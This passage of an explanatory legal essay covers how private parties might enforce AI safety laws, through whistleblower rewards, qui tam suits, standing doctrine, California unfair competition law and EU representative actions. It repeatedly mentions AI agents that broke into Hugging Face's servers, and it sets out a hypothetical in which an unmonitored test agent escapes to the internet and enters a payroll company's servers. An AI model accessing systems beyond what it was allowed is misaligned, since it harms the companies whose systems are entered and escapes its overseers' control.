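An employee must first send the employer and the state's labour agency a notice describing the facts and the alleged violations. If the agency does not say within 65 days that it will investigate, the employee can sue. The notice gives the state a chance to act first, though the agency investigates few of these cases.

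Employers complained that PAGA encouraged lawyers to threaten huge penalties over minor mistakes, such as a wrong address on a payslip. In 2024, business groups withdrew a ballot measure to replace the Act in return for a reform. Employees who had suffered one violation could previously sue over others that affected only their colleagues, but now, with limited exceptions, they must have personally suffered each violation they allege. Employers that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice generally pay no more than 15% of the normal penalty, and those that take such steps within 60 days after the notice generally pay no more than 30%. The reform also raised the employees' share of the penalties from 25% to 35%, with the rest going to the state.

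PAGA cannot enforce SB 53's safety duties, because legislators put them in the Business and Professions Code. A similar law for AI could let an employee notify the attorney general that a developer had violated its safety framework, then sue for the penalty if the attorney general did not act within 65 days. That law would need a different rule about who may sue, since skipping a test for biological weapons risk does not violate the rights of the engineer who notices it.

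It would also need a different division of the money. Under PAGA, the 35% goes to all the affected employees, not just the one who sues. If a $1 million penalty produced $350,000 for 500 employees, each would get $700. PAGA works mainly because the employer has to pay a successful employee's lawyers. This gives lawyers a reason to bring cases even when the employee has none, which helps explain how much enforcement the Act has produced and why employers distrust it.

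### Why relators can sue in federal court

Federal courts generally require plaintiffs to have suffered an injury themselves, but a relator under the False Claims Act sues over money the government lost. The Supreme Court explained in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) why relators can still sue.

Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for the Vermont agency, alleged that it had exaggerated its employees' hours to obtain more federal money. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Stevens had standing because the Act in effect transfers part of the government's claim for damages to the relator, and someone who receives a claim from an injured party can sue over that party's injury. The chance of a reward did not itself give Stevens standing, just as a person cannot acquire standing by betting on the result of a case. Scalia also pointed to the long history of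 qui tam suits in England and early America. Stevens still lost, because the Court held that relators cannot use the Act to sue a state.

This theory clearly works when the government has lost money. But a developer that violates an AI safety statute would usually owe a penalty without having taken anything from the government. In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), a federal appeals court allowed a relator to sue over bow ties that the company had marked with expired patents. It held that violating the statute in itself injured the United States, and that Congress could let a private person sue over that injury. Congress could therefore probably let informants sue for part of an AI safety penalty, although the Supreme Court has not decided whether this kind of injury is enough to support such a suit.

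### The constitutional challenge in Zafirov

Defendants also argue that the Constitution does not allow a private person to enforce federal law, even if a relator has standing. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, sued her employer and several insurers in 2019, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get larger payments from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case, becoming the first federal judge to strike down the qui tam provisions. She held that relators exercise so much government power that they are "officers of the United States", whom only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint.

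The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed her decision on 1 September 2026. National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* explains that the court did not consider a relator an officer, because a relator's role lasts only for a single case and so is not a "continuing position" established by law.

The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the trial court, one based on the clause that gives executive power to the president and the other on the president's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. According to Mondaq's *FCA At A Crossroads*, the defendants argued that relators conduct cases in the government's name without meaningful supervision. The government, which supported Zafirov, replied that relators cannot direct its resources and that such suits were routine in the early United States. It can also point to *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision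 that let the Justice Department step into a case it had earlier declined to join and have it dismissed over the relator's objection.

Relators can therefore still sue for now, but the question may reach the Supreme Court, where three justices have suggested considering it. According to National Law Review, immediate review is less likely because the appeals courts agree with each other and part of the case remains undecided.

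If the Supreme Court sided with the defendants, the SEC could continue to pay rewards, because its own officials decide which cases to bring. California could also keep PAGA, since the clauses at issue limit only the federal government. Supporters of rewards for AI safety informants can reduce the constitutional risk by choosing a reward programme like the SEC's or a state law like PAGA.

### Musk's attempt to involve California's attorney general

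Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that it had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. He needed relator status from California's attorney general to enforce that purpose on the public's behalf.

An applicant normally sends the attorney general a proposed complaint and the supporting facts. If the attorney general thinks the case is in the public interest, the applicant, called the relator, can bring it in the name of the people of California, usually at their own expense. The attorney general keeps control of the case and can take it over or withdraw it. The relator has much less independence than a qui tam relator, but the state can use the relator's money and evidence in a case it lacks the staff to bring.

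Musk named California Attorney General Rob Bonta as a party in his federal lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta asked the judge around the end of January 2025 to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court, barred the claim against him, and that Musk had not stated a valid one. Naming an attorney general in a lawsuit does not make the plaintiff a relator or force the attorney general to take the plaintiff's side.

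Bonta's office later declined to support the case, saying it did not see how the lawsuit served the public interest. The office had reason to be cautious, because Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. If Musk had sued in California's name, he could have used the state's authority to weaken a rival he also wanted to buy. He went to trial on his own claims, which relied on his donations and on promises he said OpenAI's leaders had made to him.

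A person with a private motive can still be right about the law, and Musk's trial produced evidence that campaign groups later sent to Bonta. A group without a commercial interest might have a better chance of becoming a relator. It could, for example, ask Bonta for permission to sue to enforce the safety commitments OpenAI made in October 2025, but he would first have to accept that OpenAI had broken them.

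### Whether rewards attract false claims

Opponents of qui tam suits, and Mondaq's *Previewing Appellate Arguments On Whether The False Claims Act's Qui Tam Provisions*, argue that relators put their own profit ahead of the public interest. Congress offered informants money in 1863 because it knew they would want it. It is more useful to ask whether larger rewards bring in worse cases.

The old federal law on false patent marking, the subject of the Brooks Brothers case, let anyone sue a company that deceptively marked a product as patented and keep half of the penalty, which was up to $500 per offence. In December 2009 an appeals court held that each item counted as a separate offence. Lawyers soon filed hundreds of suits, many of them over expired patents on ordinary goods. One patent lawyer had already sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion cup lids. His half of the maximum penalty would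 have been about $5.4 trillion, but Solo Cup won because it had not meant to deceive anyone. In 2011 Congress abolished private suits for the penalty.

The SEC has had trouble with unhelpful tips too. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in the 2025 financial year, and it barred five claimants from the programme for frivolous award claims. It also refused awards to 275 people, but their information was not necessarily false, because the SEC refuses an award if its staff never used the tip or the person did not submit it properly.

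There is better evidence that rewards expose real fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41% of those in health care, where qui tam suits are common because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may also contribute to the gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits, using differences in court rulings to compare stronger and weaker financial incentives. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak cases.

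The billions recovered each year are less conclusive evidence, because companies often settle without admitting fault and may pay to avoid the risk of triple damages. But relators produce far more cases and recoveries than the government does alone. From 1986 to September 2022, they filed 15,246 of the 21,480 actions under the False Claims Act (71%), and their suits recovered more than $50 billion.

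Lawsuits over AI safety frameworks could resemble those under either kind of law. A false certification to a federal agency resembles ordinary contract fraud, which courts know how to judge. A dispute over the wording of a public framework is more like the patent-marking cases. Anyone can compare a published statement with a company's conduct, and SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If outsiders could sue for a share of its penalties, developers would have even more reason to keep their frameworks vague. California could avoid this by paying only for tips that lead the attorney general to bring a successful case, but an informant whose tip the office ignored could not pursue the case alone.

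## Who has standing to sue a developer directly

If an authority does not act and no law lets an informant sue in the government's name, anyone who wants a court to judge a developer has to sue in their own name. They need both a legal claim and standing, which people often confuse. A claim under a statute requires a private right of action.

A person can meet one requirement and fail the other. Hugging Face has a stake because OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, but it cannot seek a penalty under SB 53 because only the attorney general can. If Congress let every American sue over a skipped safety test, federal courts would still turn most of them away because they would have no personal stake.

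### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The test that judges use to apply this limit comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), and a plaintiff must meet all three parts of it:

- **Injury:** the plaintiff has suffered, or will soon suffer, a real harm that affects them personally.
- **Causation:** the harm results from the defendant's conduct and not from someone else's independent choice.
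- **Redress:** a win in court would probably repair or prevent the harm.

In *Lujan*, conservation groups challenged a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. One of their members intended to return to Egypt, where she hoped to see Nile crocodiles. Another intended to return to Sri Lanka in the hope of seeing elephants and leopards, but admitted that she did not know when. The Supreme Court held that such "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury.

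An AI researcher who sues because a developer skipped a test for biological weapons risk has the same problem, because understanding a danger better than anyone else does not make someone a victim of it.

The groups also relied on a clause in the Endangered Species Act that allows "any person" to sue over a violation. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a right that anyone may enforce, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws. The Court accepted that people can sue to enforce a legal procedure that protects a concrete interest of their own. For example, someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam.

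### Harm that has not happened yet

Most AI safety duties exist to prevent future harm, and plaintiffs struggle to establish standing on that basis. In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications, because they feared it would pick up their own conversations with people abroad. The justices held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear did not meet that standard because it depended on five uncertain steps, including a choice by the government to target their contacts and approval from a special court.

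A similar chain of events would separate a skipped biological weapons test from harm to any particular person. The model would have to be capable of helping to make a weapon, someone who wanted one would have to use the model, the remaining safeguards would have to fail, that user would have to make and release the weapon, and the plaintiff would have to be among the victims. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the plaintiff's risk would be about 3% (0.5^5). The last two steps are presumably far less likely than 50%.

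The Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. This standard could help a company whose network an escaped agent is already probing. It is less clear whether a small chance of enormous harm counts as substantial. In a 1996 case about forest fires, a federal appeals court said that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability needed to establish standing. That reasoning would suit catastrophic AI risks well, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it.

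The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had also spent money on precautions, such as travelling to meet contacts in person. This did not give them standing, because people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is too speculative to support it. A business that buys extra security because it has read about rogue agents would probably lack standing for the same reason.

### Violations that harm nobody

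The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a statute that gave the plaintiffs a clear right to sue. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a credit report marked him as a possible match to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files, and an appeals court approved damages of about $40 million.

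TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of these people to other businesses during the period at issue. The justices held, again by five to four, that the reports had harmed those people's reputations and that they could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a violation of someone's legal rights is not an injury in fact unless it also causes them concrete harm.

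In TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court held that people whose credit files contained a misleading terrorist-watchlist alert could not sue for damages in federal court if the alert was never sent to a third party. A developer's violation of its safety framework is usually similar, because it has not yet caused anyone concrete harm. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion compared a woman in Maine whose land a factory has polluted with a stranger in Hawaii who sues over the same pollution. Even if Congress gave both a right to damages, only the woman in Maine could use it in federal court. A sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for a court order to prevent it, but the risk alone does not support a claim for damages.

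Four justices thought this took too much power from Congress. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that people had always been able to sue over violations of their individual rights without proving further harm. Justice Elena Kagan would have required a concrete injury but generally deferred to Congress on what counts as one. Even Thomas's approach might not help someone suing over a safety framework, because he distinguished individual rights from duties a company owes to the public as a whole.

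### Groups that spend money opposing a practice

A watchdog group might argue that a developer's violation harmed the group itself by forcing it to spend money on research and campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this theory in 2024 in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged the relaxed rules for an abortion drug, and said they had paid for studies, petitions and public education in response. The justices held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing", since otherwise any organisation could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar against it.

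The associations had relied on a 1982 case about HOME, a group that helped people find housing. A landlord had interfered with that service by falsely telling HOME's black employees that no apartments were available. The Supreme Court compared HOME to a shop that receives defective goods from a manufacturer. An AI group could perhaps use the same argument if it advised schools on which chatbots were safe and a developer gave it false test results. A group that only publishes criticism of developers could not use this argument.

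### California's rules for private plaintiffs

Article III does not bind state courts, so a person with no standing in federal court may still be able to sue in California. But California also limits who can sue. Its Unfair Competition Law once allowed anyone to sue on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to send payment demands to small businesses such as car repair shops over trivial violations, and in 2004 voters approved Proposition 64 to stop this. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

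Private plaintiffs can get a court order to stop the practice and recover money the defendant took from them, but they cannot get damages or the $2,500 penalties that the attorney general can seek.

It is uncertain whether private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law to enforce SB 53. The state's Supreme Court has let them sue under that law over violations of statutes they could not enforce directly, unless legislators clearly ruled this out. A developer would argue that SB 53 does rule it out by reserving penalty cases for the attorney general. A plaintiff could reply that the clause covers only penalties, not requests for a court order.

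Under public nuisance law, a private person can sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to them, which generally means they suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, not merely more of it. If a company blocks a road, drivers who take a detour cannot sue, but someone who crashes into the obstruction can. Similarly, everyone with an internet connection may face some risk from a developer's unsafe tests, but only the organisations its agents break into have a special injury.

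Neither restriction applies to the attorney general, who can sue under both laws without showing that the state lost anything. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is doing this in the state's pending case against OpenAI.

### A watchdog group's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack

Seven weeks before Bonta sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed its own case against OpenAI in San Francisco. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST said that as far as it knew, no AI had hacked it. It is using the Unfair Competition Law to seek an order barring OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

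LASST would almost certainly lack standing in federal court. In California, its best precedent is a 2023 decision in which the state's Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours helping doctors respond to an Aetna policy that the association considered unlawful. The court held that a group loses money or property if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but that the cost of preparing a lawsuit does not count. LASST therefore has to show that it spent resources responding to OpenAI's conduct apart from preparing a lawsuit, which may be harder for a legal organisation than for a medical one.

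OpenAI can also ask the courts to reconsider the Aetna decision. Proposition 64 referred to injury under the US Constitution's standing requirements, and the California court relied partly on federal cases that the US Supreme Court read more narrowly a year later. LASST can answer that California judges interpret California statutes and need not follow every change in federal law. The private groups that sued five AI companies in November under the same law will face this dispute too, unless they can show some other loss.

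If LASST has standing, it still has to prove that OpenAI broke the law. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused access to them, without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The group also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". But that law applies when an AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and LASST says it was not hacked, so OpenAI can argue that the law does not apply here.

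### One violation and five plaintiffs

Suppose a developer in San Francisco promises in its SB 53 safety framework that staff will monitor every test of its AI agents, and repeats the promise in its advertising. One weekend it leaves a test unattended. An agent reaches the internet and enters the servers of a payroll company in Sacramento, which spends $300,000 investigating the intrusion and restoring damaged files. The table shows each potential plaintiff's prospects of suing the developer successfully.

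| Plaintiff | Best claim | Injury it must show | Likely result | What it could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The state** | SB 53, unfair competition, public nuisance | None | The court hears the case | Penalties and a court order |
| **A watchdog group** | Unfair competition | Resources spent on the problem apart from the lawsuit | Uncertain in California; fails in federal court | A court order |
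| **A paying user** | Unfair competition, based on the advertising | Money paid because of the promise | The court hears the case if the user relied on the promise | A partial refund and perhaps a court order |
| **The payroll company** | Computer misuse, negligence | Losses from the intrusion | The court hears the case | Damages and perhaps a court order |
| **A rival developer** | False advertising | Sales lost because of the promise | Possible, but hard to prove | Damages and a court order |

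The state can rely on the broken promise alone. It does not need the payroll company's cooperation to have standing, although it would want the company's logs as evidence.

The watchdog group is in much the same position as LASST. Its case for standing is stronger if it was already running a project on AI agents and had to divert staff from other work to warn businesses about this developer.

The intrusion did not harm the user, so the user's claim has to rest on the money they paid. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), California's Supreme Court let customers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they had paid for locks they would not otherwise have bought. The AI user must similarly have seen the promise and relied on it. If the promise accounted for $2 of a $20 monthly subscription, a year's refund would be $24, so the case makes financial sense only for a large group.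 With 500,000 qualifying customers, the refunds would total $12 million. Developers often try to prevent group lawsuits with terms of service that require individual arbitration.

The payroll company has the clearest injury. It can sue under California's computer-misuse statute, and because the agent harmed this plaintiff, the developer could not defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy. The company would still have to prove that the developer acted knowingly, which may be difficult if nobody was watching the test. LASST also has to prove knowledge, and it argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026).

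A negligence claim would not require the payroll company to prove knowledge. The company cannot sue for a violation of SB 53, but it can use the safety framework as evidence of which precautions the developer considered sensible. California courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the damaged files could help the company show that its loss was not purely financial.

Even the payroll company might not be able to get a federal court to order the developer to test more safely. A plaintiff needs standing for each remedy it seeks, and a past injury alone does not give it standing to seek an order about future conduct. The company would have to show a real likelihood that the developer's agents would harm it again.

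Companies with good claims may also choose not to sue. California Political Review reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy the company. Nvidia supplies the chips that OpenAI's models run on, so it has little reason to sue a major customer.

A rival developer can sue under the federal law on false advertising, but consumers cannot. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that the false statements harmed its sales or reputation. A lost contract would be good evidence if the customer had chosen the other developer because it promised monitoring. Saying that it spends more on safety would not be enough. The rival would also need an advertisement containing the promise, because a court might not treat a safety framework published to satisfy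 a statute as advertising.

### Citizen suits under environmental law

Environmental law offers a model for letting private citizens enforce public duties. The Clean Water Act allows citizens to sue a polluter for violating its permit, but they must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They cannot sue if the state or federal government has already gone to court and is "diligently prosecuting" the violation. A judge can order the polluter to comply and impose a penalty, which can now exceed $60,000 a day for each violation. The penalty goes to the US Treasury rather than to the citizens, but the judge can make the polluter pay their legal costs.

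The Supreme Court's decision in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) shows how the injury requirement limits these suits. A Chicago manufacturer had failed since 1988 to file annual reports on its hazardous chemicals. An environmental group sent notice in 1995, and the company filed all the missing reports before the group could sue. The EPA took no action. The Court held that the group lacked standing because a penalty paid to the Treasury would not repair any harm the late reports had caused its members, and the group had not alleged that the violations were continuing or likely to recur.

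In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), environmental groups sued the operator of a waste incinerator in South Carolina for releasing too much mercury into a river. The trial court found 489 violations of the mercury limit between 1987 and 1995, but no proof that they had damaged the river. The Supreme Court still held, by seven votes to two, that the groups had standing, because some of their members lived nearby and had stopped fishing or swimming there out of reasonable concern about the pollution. The violations were continuing when the groups sued, so a penalty could protect those members by deterring further violations, even though the money went to the Treasury.

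Laidlaw had tried to block the suit by asking the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and the company paid the filing fee. The state sued on the last day of the notice period and settled the next day for $100,000. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizens continue. An AI statute that gave the attorney general priority would need a similar safeguard against friendly settlements.

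### Whether citizen suits would work for AI safety

If Congress added a citizen-suit clause to a federal AI safety law, a plaintiff's standing to sue would depend on the kind of violation. Not receiving information can sometimes count as an injury. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over records that they said a political group had to disclose. After *TransUnion*, the plaintiff also has to show that the missing information had some adverse effect on them.

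| Violation | Closest case | Could a private person sue in federal court? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports an incident late, but before anyone sues | *Steel Co.* | Almost certainly not |
| It skips a test and nothing happens | *TransUnion* | Almost certainly not |
| It does not publish its safety framework | *Akins* | Perhaps a hospital that needs the framework to choose a model |
| Its agents repeatedly break into a public software library | *Laidlaw* | Probably the library, and perhaps programmers who stop using it |

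The clause would therefore work worst for duties meant to prevent accidents. A missing test doesn't affect an identifiable group of people the way a polluted river affects those who live near it. By the time a model has injured someone, that person may already have a negligence claim and have less need for a citizen suit.

The 60-day notice could still be useful. In *Steel Co.* the group lost in court, but the company had filed its reports after receiving the notice. A developer might run a missing test if it thought someone might have standing, but it would have much less reason to do so once its lawyers had worked out that nobody did.

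A state can avoid this problem by letting people without an injury sue in its own courts. California does so under Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone can sue in the public interest 60 days after giving notice, unless the attorney general or another public prosecutor is already pursuing the case diligently. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and the private plaintiff receives a quarter of the penalty. Businesses complain that some lawyers use the law mainly to collect settlements over minor exposures.

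California could add a similar clause to SB 53 and reduce this risk by leaving out the plaintiff's share of the penalty. It could limit the clause to clear duties, such as publishing the framework or performing a test that the developer specifically promised in the framework. A plaintiff would still need evidence to begin the case, so the clause would be most useful to people with a source inside the developer.

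### Representative actions in the European Union

EU law lets some organisations sue without having been harmed themselves. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, each member state designates "qualified entities", mainly consumer associations, that can sue businesses on consumers' behalf. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws they can enforce. An association that wants to bring cases in other member states must be a nonprofit that has worked publicly on consumer protection for at least 12 months and is independent of businesses with an interest in the case.

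The violation must be one that harms or "may harm" consumers' collective interests. If the association only wants a court to stop the practice, it does not have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The association can therefore sue before an accident far more easily than it could in an American federal court. To seek compensation or refunds, it must identify the consumers or group of consumers who would benefit. National law determines whether those consumers must join the case or are included automatically.

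The route suits a claim against the provider of a chatbot that fails to tell users they are talking to a machine. It is less certain to work against a model provider that skips a systemic-risk assessment under Article 55. An association could argue that consumers use the model every day and that an unassessed danger may harm them. The provider would reply that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, and that a risk to the whole public is not a consumer matter. The association could answer that Article 110 covers the whole Act, with no exception for model providers, but it would still have to persuade a national court.

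Individual researchers cannot bring these cases, and most AI safety groups cannot unless a member state designates them. The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so the payroll company would have to sue for itself. A European researcher with evidence of a violation would therefore need to persuade an established consumer association to take the case and pay for it.
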